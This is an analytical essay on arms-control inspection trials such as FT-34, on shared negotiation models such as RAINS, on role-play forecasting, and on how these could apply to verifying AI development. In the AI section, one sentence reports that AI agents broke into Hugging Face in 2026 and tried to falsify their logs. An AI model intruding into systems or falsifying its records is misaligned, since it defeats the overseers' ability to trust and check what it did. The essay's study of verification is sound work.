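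The trial, Field Test 34 (FT-34), ran from June to October at four plants that routinely dismantled old weapons. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) gives the results. The 26 inspectors, all but one serving officers, examined 40 real weapons and 32 fakes made from training bombs, artillery shells and missile parts. Inspectors had to call an item real unless they could give a reason to doubt it. Classification specialists watched every inspection and listed the secrets it exposed.

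Teams worked at four levels of access, each adding to the one before. After the trial, experts scored how much a foreign state would gain from the information available at each level. They also scored a fifth level, at which inspectors would watch the whole disassembly. Nobody tried this level at the plants, but other specialists judged the same weapons on paper as if they had that access.

| Access | All calls correct | Fakes spotted | Classified items exposed | Value to a foreign state (average score) |
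| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside of the weapon only | 48% | 3% | 34 | 9 |
| Open access doors, Geiger counters | 68% | 40% | 41 | 18 |
| Photographs, instruments that identify radioactive material | 75% | 53% | 60 | 27 |
| X-ray plates | 80% | 62% | 112 | 97 |
| Full disassembly (on paper) | 100% | 100% | Not counted | 445 |

At the lowest level, the inspectors were right less than 56% of the time, which is the score they would have got by calling every item real. They spotted almost no fakes and wrongly rejected 15% of the real weapons, and under a treaty each of those rejections could have led to a false accusation.

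Even the better results overstate how well inspectors would detect cheating, because a government that wanted to cheat would use only its best fakes. The organisers used four kinds of fake. They designed three to fail at successively higher levels of access, and the fourth, adapted from an anti-aircraft missile, to pass at every level tested.

These detection rates also change the inspection game. If a visiting inspector finds a violation with probability *d*, a violation during a visit gives the inspector an average score of 2*d* − 1. When *d* is below 50%, this score is negative and the country gains on average by cheating even while the inspector is there, so it has no reason to stay honest in either period. In FT-34, detection rates exceeded 50% only when inspectors had instruments that could identify radioactive material. A lower detection rate would deter a government that feared exposure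 more than it valued a successful violation, but inspectors would need more access if the fakes improved.

Inspectors did far worse in the laboratories, where they had to confirm the purity and content of the uranium and plutonium from the weapons. The hosts secretly tampered with 187 tests, and the inspectors caught seven. They caught most of these by luck, when equipment broke down or a technician mentioned in front of them that someone had changed part of an instrument overnight. A final team of three professional scientists faced twelve deceptions and caught none.

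Simple bookkeeping also failed. The inspectors compared the weight of the weapons going in with the weight of the material coming out, and for one batch they could not account for 800 pounds. That was only about 3% of an average batch's weight, but it equalled 93% of the uranium and plutonium recovered from a batch.

According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), staff at the Commission, which owned the plants, had doubted the trial's value beforehand. The trial had little visible effect on treaties, since no arms control treaty has yet required states to let foreign inspectors watch warheads being dismantled. It was much more useful as a rehearsal, because it showed that inspectors could deduce the dimensions of some weapons' nuclear cores from empty shipping containers, which were not classified when stored on their own. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency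 concluded that planners could not anticipate every problem, and recommended another full trial, with the actual weapons and buildings, before any foreign inspector arrived.

### When inspection itself is a threat

In FT-34, greater access made inspectors more accurate but also exposed more secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In the paper's model, one state could arm and another monitors it. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

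In the model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always find a workable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violation would leave both sides where they would have been without an agreement, and until then they would save the cost of an arms race.

Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most often at presidential palaces and sites belonging to the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. On this account, Iraq refused inspections that could have shown it had suspended its programmes because they might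 also have helped to bring down Saddam.

The argument also explains why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared it was.

Coe and Vaynman treat the danger as something governments perceive, and perceptions can change for political reasons. In the INF talks, Soviet leaders dropped their long-standing opposition to inspection partly because they decided their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than military strength. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

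Coe and Vaynman do not discuss FT-34, but the trial is a fair test of their argument because it measured both accuracy and exposure. It supports them on the basic conflict between the two. Adding X-rays to the third level of access let inspectors spot another nine fakes in every hundred, but the experts' score for the value of the exposed information more than tripled. The count of classified items somewhat overstates the leakage because inspectors saw some secrets more than once. With each secret counted once, the total rose from 33 at the lowest level of access to 60 at the highest.

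However, much of the leakage came from the plants themselves. The agency estimated that, at the third level, a purpose-built plant with standard tools and disguised materials would expose only five classified items instead of 60. Both governments might accept the bargain if inspectors there could still spot half the fakes, but nobody tested whether they could. The model also leaves out the danger that a state without nuclear weapons might learn how to build them. This worried the Americans in 1967 because they expected inspectors from other countries to attend.

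### Showing less

Negotiators have since looked for ways to answer an inspector's question without revealing much else. In the early 1980s the United States proposed INF inspections at any place and any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The eventual arrangement gave inspectors access to a single missile production plant, where a sensor detected whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

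Britain held practice inspections at its own military sites while governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, to see what would happen if another country demanded access at short notice. Officials found they could protect secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random. The 1993 convention adopted this approach, called managed access. Of the trials described here, these had the clearest effect on a treaty's text. But no member state demanded a short-notice inspection of another in the convention's first 25 years, so the evidence that managed access works still comes from practice inspections.

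Britain and Norway applied the same idea to warheads. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive source stood in for the warhead, so the exercise put no real weapon secrets at risk. The two countries also built an information barrier, a device that measures radiation from a closed container but shows only a red or a green light. The barrier protects the design of a weapon, but it brings back the problem of the FT-34 laboratories. The host must be sure that the device records nothing secret, and the inspectors must be sure that the host has not rigged the light.

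France and Germany continued this work with the NuDiVe exercise, held at the Jülich research centre in 2019 and 2022. An international team practised tracking the nuclear material from a mock warhead through dismantlement to make sure that nobody diverted any. Using substitutes made both projects safe and repeatable, but prevented them from measuring how much an inspector would learn from a real weapon.

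The largest of these exercises took place in Jordan in late 2014. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty spent five weeks searching an area near the Dead Sea for signs of an imaginary nuclear test, using most of the techniques the treaty permits. Staff practised moving heavy equipment, working with a host government and narrowing down a large search area. The treaty has not entered into force, so they cannot yet carry out a real inspection.

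### Trying the same thing with AI

Governments could test methods of inspecting AI development in the same way, most obviously chip counts, data centre audits and checks of training records. There is no known trial of these methods between rival governments in 2025 or 2026, and no known national rehearsal on the scale of FT-34. Baker and colleagues' call for pilot programmes therefore remains largely unanswered.

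A government could first test inspection rules domestically, as the United States did in 1967. For a chip count, one team would move some of a data centre's chips elsewhere or replace them with older ones, then declare what the centre contains. Another team would check the declaration. The organisers could measure how many missing chips the inspectors noticed, how often they made false accusations and how long the work took. The unexplained 800 pounds in FT-34 show why the size of the error matters. A 3% miscount across a million chips would leave 30,000 unaccounted for, enough for a large secret training run.

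An audit could use levels of access, like those for the bombs. At the lowest level, inspectors might see only the outside of the building and its electricity use. At higher levels, they could walk through the halls, then measure the traffic between chips, and finally read the software and its logs. Some of the computing would break the rules, and the host's security staff would list everything the inspectors could have learned. Negotiators could then compare how many violations inspectors caught at each level with the secrets the host exposed, and judge whether any level might suit both sides.

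Coe and Vaynman's reasoning gives grounds for both hope and worry about such an audit. They expect less conflict between transparency and security where civilian companies own the sites and few military secrets lie nearby, which describes many commercial data centres. They expect more where the forbidden activity closely resembles a permitted one, which is true of AI because the same chips can train a banned model or serve ordinary customers. Data centres also hold finished AI models. If an inspector stole one, it could be running within days, whereas a stolen bomb design would take years and a supply of uranium to use.

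For training records, a developer would give inspectors its log of a training run and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would repeat a short stretch of the run and check that it led from one saved copy to the next. As in Dresher's game, the developer must not know in advance which stretch they will choose. The laboratory results from 1967 suggest that inspectors should also repeat the stretch on computers they control. A record may be false even if no government decided to cheat. For example, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 tried to falsify their logs.

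The organisers would have to include records altered by people as skilled as the developer's own engineers. In FT-34, the hosts' laboratory staff did the tampering, which is a large part of why so few inspectors noticed it. If less skilled people altered the records, the trial would overstate how often inspectors could catch a capable government cheating.

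## When has a shared computer model helped countries agree?

Before inspectors can check a limit, governments have to agree on what it is and who will bear the cost. In three negotiations outside arms control, on seabed mining, acid rain and climate change, delegates could consult a shared computer model. The evidence is strong that the model shaped the acid rain treaty, and weaker that one shaped the terms for seabed mining. People learn from the climate model, but there is little evidence that it has altered a treaty.

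### Seabed mining

Metal-rich lumps called nodules cover parts of the deep ocean floor. In the 1970s the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea had to decide what companies would pay an international authority for the right to mine them. Nobody had yet mined nodules commercially, so delegates had no financial records to help them judge how much a mine could afford to pay.

A team at MIT led by J. D. Nyhart had built a cost model of such a mine, with money from the US Department of Commerce. It followed one hypothetical project from exploration to the sale of nickel, copper and cobalt. The user entered the cost of the ships and processing plant, the tonnage of nodules, metal prices, and any fees and taxes under discussion. The model calculated the project's yearly income and spending, and from these the investors' rate of return. A delegate could propose a fee and see how much it would lower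 the return.

*Getting to Yes*, a negotiation manual by Roger Fisher and William Ury, tells the best-known story about the model. India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million for each site, and the United States had proposed no initial fee. In the MIT model, the Indian fee made mining almost impossible because it was due about five years before a mine earned anything. The Indian delegate agreed to reconsider. The Americans, who had relied mostly on figures from mining companies, learned from the model that a mine could bear some initial fee, and they also changed their position.

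The date of a payment can matter as much as its size. Suppose a company needs a return of 15% a year, while the authority could borrow at 5% (both rates are invented). Paying $60 million now costs the company as much as paying $121 million in five years, but the authority values it the same as receiving only $77 million then. Both would therefore prefer a payment of $100 million in five years to $60 million now. A model can help delegates quickly find such bargains, which they can easily miss when haggling over the size of one fee.

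Delegates had reason to distrust a model that the US government had paid for. But the MIT team had no mining project to promote, and some of its results were awkward for the US government. Quaker and Methodist groups also hosted meetings away from the formal talks, where delegates could question the modellers. In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) concluded from four such cases that a model can mediate if it appears independent and credible. Such a model allows a delegate to be "convinced" by a calculation without conceding anything to an opponent.

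The final 1982 convention required companies to pay $500,000 with each application and $1 million a year until production began. A company could then pay either a royalty on its metal or a smaller royalty plus a share of its mining profits. The profit share started at 35% and rose with the company's rate of return, to as much as 70% in later years. Delegates who disagreed about how profitable mining would be could still accept this sliding scale, because a highly profitable mine would pay a large share of its profits and a struggling one would pay less.

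No company ever paid on these terms. *Law in the Making* (Richardson) recounts that in March 1981, as delegates gathered for what many hoped would be the last session, the new Reagan administration announced that it was not prepared to conclude the convention. Its objections went well beyond the fees and included limits on production and a duty to share mining technology. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) describes the financial agreement as sophisticated, but that agreement did not settle the other objections. Sebenius had already warned that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values clash.

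The economics also changed. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) observed that the prospects for seabed mining seemed to be deteriorating while governments were still arguing over the rules. In 1994 a further agreement cancelled the detailed payment schedule and the $1 million annual fee. It required only that payments be fair and comparable with those for mining on land, and left the rates to be set later. When the International Seabed Authority returned to the rates in 2018, it commissioned another financial model from MIT.

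The first model was therefore of little use for forecasting the mining industry. It was better at comparing payment terms, because a large fee due years before any income makes a mine less profitable whether metal prices are high or low.

### Acid rain

Sulphur dioxide from power stations can drift across several borders before it falls as acid rain, which kills fish and damages forests. In 1985 European governments agreed to a flat 30% cut in sulphur emissions. They did so without an integrated computer model (*Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*). For the next agreement they planned a flat 60% cut.

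The alternative came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, which had begun work on a model called RAINS in 1983. Hordijk and Amann, who both led the project, give an insiders' account of how the model works in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (2007).

RAINS first estimates each country's emissions from its energy use and pollution controls. It then calculates the total deposition at each place, using a table of the share of each country's sulphur that lands in each part of Europe. The model compares this total with the critical load, which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest annual deposition unlikely to harm an ecosystem in the long term. The critical load is higher for limestone soils, which neutralise acid, than for granite soils. Finally, RAINS searches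 for the cheapest set of national emission cuts that meets a chosen target.

An invented example shows why the cheapest cuts are unequal. Countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and removing a unit costs €1 million in either country. The wind carries 10% of A's emissions and 2% of B's onto the same forest. The forest therefore receives 12 units, but its critical load is 7.

| | Equal percentage cuts | Cheapest cuts |
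| --- | --- | --- |
| A's cut | 42 units | 50 units |
| B's cut | 42 units | None |
| Sulphur reaching the forest | 7 units | 7 units |
| Total cost | €83 million | €50 million |

Cutting only in A protects the forest equally well and costs 40% less. It would remain cheaper unless removing a unit cost more than five times as much in A as in B. However, A now pays the full cost, and its power stations have to compete with B's. Hordijk and Amann acknowledge that a uniform cut at least appears fair, and that negotiators took a long time to accept anything else.

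#### How the negotiators used it

The negotiators' working group would ask for a set of runs, study the results and then ask for different ones. Two other models, from Imperial College London and the Stockholm Environment Institute, provided a comparison. No available technology could bring deposition below the critical load everywhere, so the negotiators settled on a target of closing 60% of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical loads. In the example above, the gap is 5 units, so deposition would have to fall by 3, and A would have to cut only 30 units.

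A relative target also made the results more reliable. If a model's estimates of deposition are a tenth too high both before and after a cut, the percentage improvement stays the same. IIASA's modellers advised users to trust relative changes more than absolute numbers.

One of the scenarios IIASA analysed in 1992 would cut the share of Europe's ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load from 30% in 1990 to 7%. Hordijk and Amann report that this scenario, "with minor alterations", became the basis of the Second Sulphur Protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. They put the saving compared with the flat 60% plan at several billion euros a year.

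The treaty's text supports their claim. Patt reports in *Transboundary air pollution* that Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87%, while Greece promised only 4%. It is hard to imagine negotiators arriving at such different numbers without a calculation to justify them. Germany's pledge was easier to make than it looks because the country had already ordered its large power stations to install sulphur controls in the 1980s.

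Governments did not follow the model's answer exactly. Most countries accepted the cuts that the scenario implied, but some did not. The protocol also spread the cuts over three dates, and Britain's 80% reduction was not due until 2010. Hordijk and Amann regard such choices as politicians' to make. RAINS could calculate the cheapest way to protect a forest, but it could not determine whether protecting forests mattered more than protecting people from smog.

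#### Why governments trusted the numbers

National experts checked their own countries' data in one-to-one sessions with IIASA, and governments supplied many of the critical loads themselves. A country whose sulphur pollution crossed borders could therefore dispute a figure before the model produced a result the country disliked. Scientific organisations in both East and West funded IIASA, and its researchers came from many countries. Hordijk and Amann think a purely Russian or Swedish model would have met with suspicion.

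Funding for particular studies was less evenly spread. The UN commission that hosts the talks recorded that the Nordic Council of Ministers, the Netherlands and Switzerland had paid for the modelling behind the next round (UNECE, 1998). Open data and a neutral host seem to have mattered more than who paid.

Users could also run the model themselves. *Acidification in Europe*, by Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, reports that the 1980s version already ran on a personal computer. According to IIASA's *The RAINS Model*, about 900 copies went to governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. During the talks on the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which covered four pollutants, users ran more than 8,000 scenarios online.

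Those talks are the clearest case of a model changing an agenda. Governments had just signed the sulphur protocol and planned to deal with nitrogen oxides next. At an IIASA workshop, modellers showed them that nitrogen oxide controls would be cost-effective only if governments also cut sulphur further. The governments then put sulphur back on the agenda.

#### Doubts about RAINS

Early in the sulphur talks, negotiators worried about errors in the models. Their attention later moved to the political assumptions that governments fed into the models, according to Tuinstra, Hordijk and Amann (1999), *Using computer models in international negotiations*. Negotiators may have realised that these assumptions were the larger source of uncertainty. Some delegates may also have raised doubts about the model simply to delay a vote until they had more support at home.

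Patt explains the model's success differently in *Analytic Frameworks and Politics*, arguing that critical loads looked more scientific and less political than the alternatives, and that policymakers in a hurry overlooked the judgements inside them, such as which ecosystems count and how much harm is acceptable. The current revision of the Gothenburg Protocol supports his argument. Its parties broadly support halving the damage to ecosystems, but AirClim reports that they have not settled whether this means the most sensitive ecosystems or those of medium sensitivity. Choosing the most sensitive would require much deeper emission cuts, especially in ammonia.

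The model was still useful even though, as Patt says, it contained political choices. Both sides of the present dispute can calculate what each reading would cost them, which they could not do if they were arguing about "halving the damage" in general terms.

It is harder to tell how much the treaty itself achieved. European sulphur emissions fell by more than 60% over twenty years, but part of the fall came from changes in energy use that had little to do with any protocol. An effective treaty also doesn't need a model. A study summarised by LSE estimated how emissions would have developed without the protocols of 1985, 1988 and 1991, and found that the protocols, the first of which was the flat 30% cut, had led to sizeable reductions. RAINS made a later agreement cheaper and better aimed, but that doesn't mean it made agreement possible.

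### Climate change

C-ROADS, a model from the American non-profit Climate Interactive and its research partners, is used for a simpler task than RAINS. The user enters a path of future emissions for each country or bloc, and the model calculates the resulting temperature, sea level and ocean acidity. It runs on a laptop in about a second. It does not identify the cheapest cuts or the countries that should make them.

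Most people encounter C-ROADS through a role-play called World Climate. Participants form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each delegation receives a two-page briefing, negotiates with the others and pledges an emissions path. A facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS and shows the participants the result. In the experience of the researchers who study the game, the first-round pledges always fall short of the 2°C goal and would often lead to about 3.3°C of warming. The delegations then negotiate again.

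Many participants are surprised that carbon dioxide keeps accumulating even though their pledges reduce emissions. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub that is filling about twice as fast as it drains. Emissions are the water from the tap, and oceans and plants are the drain, so turning the tap down slightly only makes the water rise more slowly.

In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) surveyed participants before and after 39 of these sessions in eight countries between 2015 and 2017. Of 2,042 participants, 42% gave usable answers. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column divides the gain by the spread of the scores, and by convention 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium.

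| What the survey measured | Before | After | Size of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowing its effects | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

These gains are modest. Half the participants still misunderstood the bathtub analogy after sessions of up to three hours. Participants who became more worried or more hopeful tended to report a stronger intention to act, but those who only learned more did not. American participants who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much as those who favoured it, which is encouraging for such a partisan subject.

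The study had no control group, so some of the gain could come from answering the same questions twice or from the facilitator's introductory talk. Rooney-Varga and colleagues also found large gains among people who started with low scores and none among those who started with high scores. They attribute this to high scorers having little room to improve. Part of the difference may also be regression to the mean, because people who score unusually low on one survey tend to score higher on the next even if nothing happens in between. This effect cannot explain the average gain across all participants. More than half the participants had chosen a climate activity or course, but the results were similar for those who had to attend.

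This study measured intentions within days of a session, mostly among students and teachers, so even a perfect version would not be evidence about treaties. *WORLD CLIMATE* (Sterman, Franck and colleagues, 2015) describes C-ROADS as a model that negotiators and policymakers use. Players of the game have ranged from schoolchildren to President Obama's climate team, according to Anthrodendum's *Role-playing urgency* (2018). This shows that the model reached influential people, but not that any of them changed a pledge because of it.

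A shared model also has a smaller role in the Paris Agreement of 2015, because each country chooses its own target and negotiators do not have to divide up a common one as they did in Oslo. A model can add up the pledges and show that they fall short, and the UN's environment agency publishes such a total every year. According to its latest figures, reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, full implementation of national plans would still mean 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming. Governments have known about the shortfall for a decade but have not settled who should close it.

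### Would rivals accept a common model of AI?

In *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations*, Hordijk (1995) distinguishes a model from the assessment process around it. The history of RAINS suggests that much of the model's influence came from this process. Governments accepted its results after years of checking data, requesting runs and arguing over targets. Even an AI model with good equations would lack this preparation if diplomats received it only a week before a summit.

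Some of the physical relations would be as well established as those for sulphur. Chips perform a known number of operations per second and use a known amount of electricity. For example, 30,000 hidden chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and are in use 40% of the time, would need about 96 days for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. American and Chinese engineers could each do this calculation and get the same answer.

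The next step is harder for AI, which has no critical load. Ecologists could test how much acid a soil neutralises, but nobody has measured how much computation is safe, and the safe amount changes as developers learn to do more with the same chips. The MIT model shows that negotiators can still use a model with very uncertain inputs, provided they use it to compare terms. For example, they could test whether monthly inspections would shorten a hidden training run more than a lower chip limit would, without agreeing on how dangerous the run would be.

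Letting countries challenge a model's inputs would be harder for AI than it was for sulphur pollution in Europe. Coal consumption was not much of a secret, and a country's neighbours could measure the sulphur that blew across the border. The number and location of a country's most advanced chips are commercially and often militarily sensitive. Governments could begin with public estimates and wide ranges, but a rival that suspected a false declaration could not check it by taking measurements on its own territory.

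There is also no obvious institution to host a shared AI model. IIASA had spent years working with scientists from both blocs before its model was used in the sulphur talks, and no AI institute is known to have similar standing in both Washington and Beijing. The MIT case offers some hope, since a model from a country with a stake in the talks won acceptance once outsiders could question its makers. But those makers were academics, whereas the companies that an AI agreement would restrict hold much of the best knowledge about frontier AI. Letting each government run its own cases would be easier, because a model of chips, thresholds and inspection dates would fit on a laptop.

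The most important difference is in what the parties want. No European government gained from acid in a neighbour's lakes, so all could accept a search for the cheapest way to reduce it. A government that wants to lead in AI may see a rival's loss as its own gain, in which case no least-cost calculation will satisfy both. Sebenius's warning about clashing values applies here, but less so to dangers that both sides fear, such as losing control of a system or a terrorist acquiring one. A joint model has better prospects if it starts with those dangers.

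RAINS also did not need to represent a breakout. A country that missed its sulphur target left its neighbours with damaged forests for a few more years, and they could raise the matter at the next meeting. Governments in an AI agreement may have only months to respond to a violation, so a model for that agreement would need to represent what they do when they suspect cheating. Parson (1995), in *Integrated assessment and environmental policy making*, listed the formation and effects of policies among the things that integrated models then represented badly.

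## How well do role-play games predict what governments do?

Role-play looks better suited than a computer model to showing what governments do when they suspect cheating, because people make the decisions. In tests on real disputes, mostly between employers and staff or between companies, student role-players predicted the outcome about twice as often as game theorists did. There is much less evidence on governments, mainly one tested case and some famous games that people remember because their predictions came true.

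### Students against game theorists

The main tests come from New Zealand. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting the outcome of six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, a threatened strike by American football players and a protest by Dutch artists over government support. Participants received a written description of a conflict and a list of possible decisions, including the one the parties actually made.

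One set of 290 people read the description and chose the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one game theorists did the same, using whatever expertise they thought relevant. Another 933 people, mostly students, acted the conflicts out. Each read one character's role, met the others in the group and negotiated, usually for an hour or less. Green counted the decision a group reached as its forecast. If a group ran out of time, he used the decision its members thought would have been reached with more time.

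Across the six conflicts, role-play forecasts were right an average of 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

In one conflict, a drug company's board decided what to do about a product, and nobody played the customers. Game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84% of the time, more often than the role-players. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, dropped this case because it involved no interaction between opposing sides. That lowered the game theorists' score to 28%, while role-play still scored 61%. The reason is sensible, but Armstrong dropped the case after seeing the results.

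In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) kept the other five conflicts and added three. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players and team owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
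| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment by a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and their managers | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The most common decision among the role-play groups was correct in seven of the eight conflicts. When Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess the scores in advance, the median guesses were 50% for game theorists and only 40% for role-play.

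Green's explanation is that role-play represents a conflict more realistically. Someone predicting alone has to imagine how each side will react to the other over several rounds, whereas role-players actually react, and sometimes get angry or change their minds.

### The dispute over Green's results

Several commentators suggested that Green's conflicts might be of a kind that game theory handles badly. He therefore chose the three new ones to match types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists improved to 39% on these, but role-play scored 63%. Green (2002) replied to his critics in *Embroiled in a conflict* and invited advocates of game theory to repeat the experiment. Armstrong had asked game theorists to suggest suitable conflicts but got no answer.

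A better objection is that Green tested game theorists, not game theory. He found no sign that they had built formal models, and students rated their explanations an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying the theory. Several experts who declined to take part said that predicting real decisions was not the purpose of game theory. Green accepts that nobody has formally tested the theory, so his results are no reason to discard a formal model such as Gan's.

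The scoring also involved judgement. One option in the supermarket case was "either A or B", which Green first counted as correct and later as half correct. The change lowered the game theorists' score in that case from 31% to 23% and left role-play at 75%. To check whether giving credit for near misses would change the comparison, he asked five people to rate from 0 to 10 how useful each possible forecast would have been. Role-play averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

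Green disguised names and details and excluded people who recognised a conflict, so participants could not rely on remembering the outcome. The disguises also removed knowledge that a real analyst would use, such as how a particular government had behaved before. In six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of options after the conflict had ended. A forecaster in a live crisis has to think of the right option first, and a government may do something that nobody put on the list.

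The research was not very independent either. Armstrong and his colleagues had collected three-quarters of the role-play forecasts in the first paper. Armstrong also discloses that he expected the reviewers to reject the paper, so he got a journal editor's permission to promise Green acceptance if Green answered their concerns reasonably. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a replication by a sceptic would be more convincing than another defence of them by someone who already supports the method.

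Only one of the eight conflicts was between governments. In 1975 Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow to Iraq, and both countries massed troops on the border. Nine of ten student groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, but so did six of eight game theorists and half of the people using unaided judgement. Students who tend to settle arguments peacefully would have got this answer without understanding either government. That tendency can't explain all of Green's results, since most groups also correctly predicted a long strike by the football players. Still, a single case between governments is very little evidence about treaties.

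### The Sigma games

The Pentagon ran its Sigma games on Vietnam between 1962 and 1967. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes how senior officials in the games repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. The 1962 game suggested that American troops, once sent, would stay for some time. According to a discussion at the Hoover Institution, the first of two games in 1964 ended in a war lasting years, with more than 500,000 American soldiers in the region. The games also pointed to possible trouble with public opinion at home.

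Among the players, John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, both recorded that the results had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964, Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought they put human emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson.

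LeMay was wrong about the war, but his complaint had some merit as a criticism of method. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* records a game with free adjudication, in which the umpires used their own judgement to decide what the bombing achieved. When a bombing raid fails in such a game, the result is the umpires' opinion, which they could have given without running the game. In this case they turned out to be right.

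The decisions of the team playing North Vietnam are better evidence. In a 1964 game, General Earle Wheeler, then the Army's chief of staff, led that team. It responded to the bombing by sending more troops south, as a former State Department official recalls in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. The planners should have been worried that an American general playing the North Vietnamese side saw an obvious reply to their plan, even if they distrusted the umpires.

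### Why famous successes mislead

A Hoover Institution announcement credits the Sigma games with predicting the dates when the bombing campaign would begin and the Marines would land at Da Nang. These matches are weak evidence, because a game contains dozens of dated events and people looking back will notice the few that match. The same selection happens across games. If a government runs 200 games, and each has a 5% chance of closely resembling some later event by luck, about ten will look prophetic and historians will write about those ten.

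*The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025) quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, as saying that officers had played the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. His remark is strong evidence that the games prepared his officers, but weak evidence that games can forecast events. If games cover nearly every course a war could take, one of them will resemble the real war, but nobody can know beforehand which one.

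A fair test would need a list of every game, with its prediction written down before the event. Most political games could not be tested this way because the crises in their scripts never happened.

### What can distort a game

Role-play games may still reveal how leaders think, even if nobody has tracked how often their predictions are correct. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that games have good ecological validity, meaning that behaviour in them resembles behaviour in the real world. Players become immersed, interact with other people and face the consequences of their choices, and some are officials who make such decisions in their jobs. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues nonetheless advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction.

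Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, objects that this understates the method's value. If a game can show what causes a decision, it should also help to predict decisions, at least as probabilities. She is right in principle, but doing this takes many runs of the same game with one feature changed, and large games are rarely repeated that often. Each Sigma game took almost 1,000 hours of work, and the American military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 cost $250 million, so running it thirty times was unrealistic.

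It is unclear how much the seniority of players matters. In Green's role-play of a nurses' dispute, two groups of experienced managers, union negotiators and mediators bargained for an hour and a half without agreeing, while student groups usually finished within an hour. When Green asked the experienced groups what would have happened next, both chose the real outcome, which 16 of the 20 student groups had also reached. Experience seems to have made agreement harder to reach without changing the forecast, though two groups are far too few to settle the matter. Schneider and Ganz report that the lessons of the Sigma games also stayed much the same as the players changed. But those players, whatever their rank, all came from the American side. Wheeler could imitate Hanoi only as well as he understood it, and American officials who play Beijing in an AI game have the same problem.

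Tecott's main doubt is that players face no real stakes. A player who orders a nuclear strike kills no one, and it is a leap to assume that a president facing the deaths of millions would think the same way. Players in Cold War games rarely used nuclear weapons, though the mathematicians' game at RAND once began with their use. Low stakes might make some players reckless and leave others free to act on principle, so an analyst cannot simply correct for the effect.

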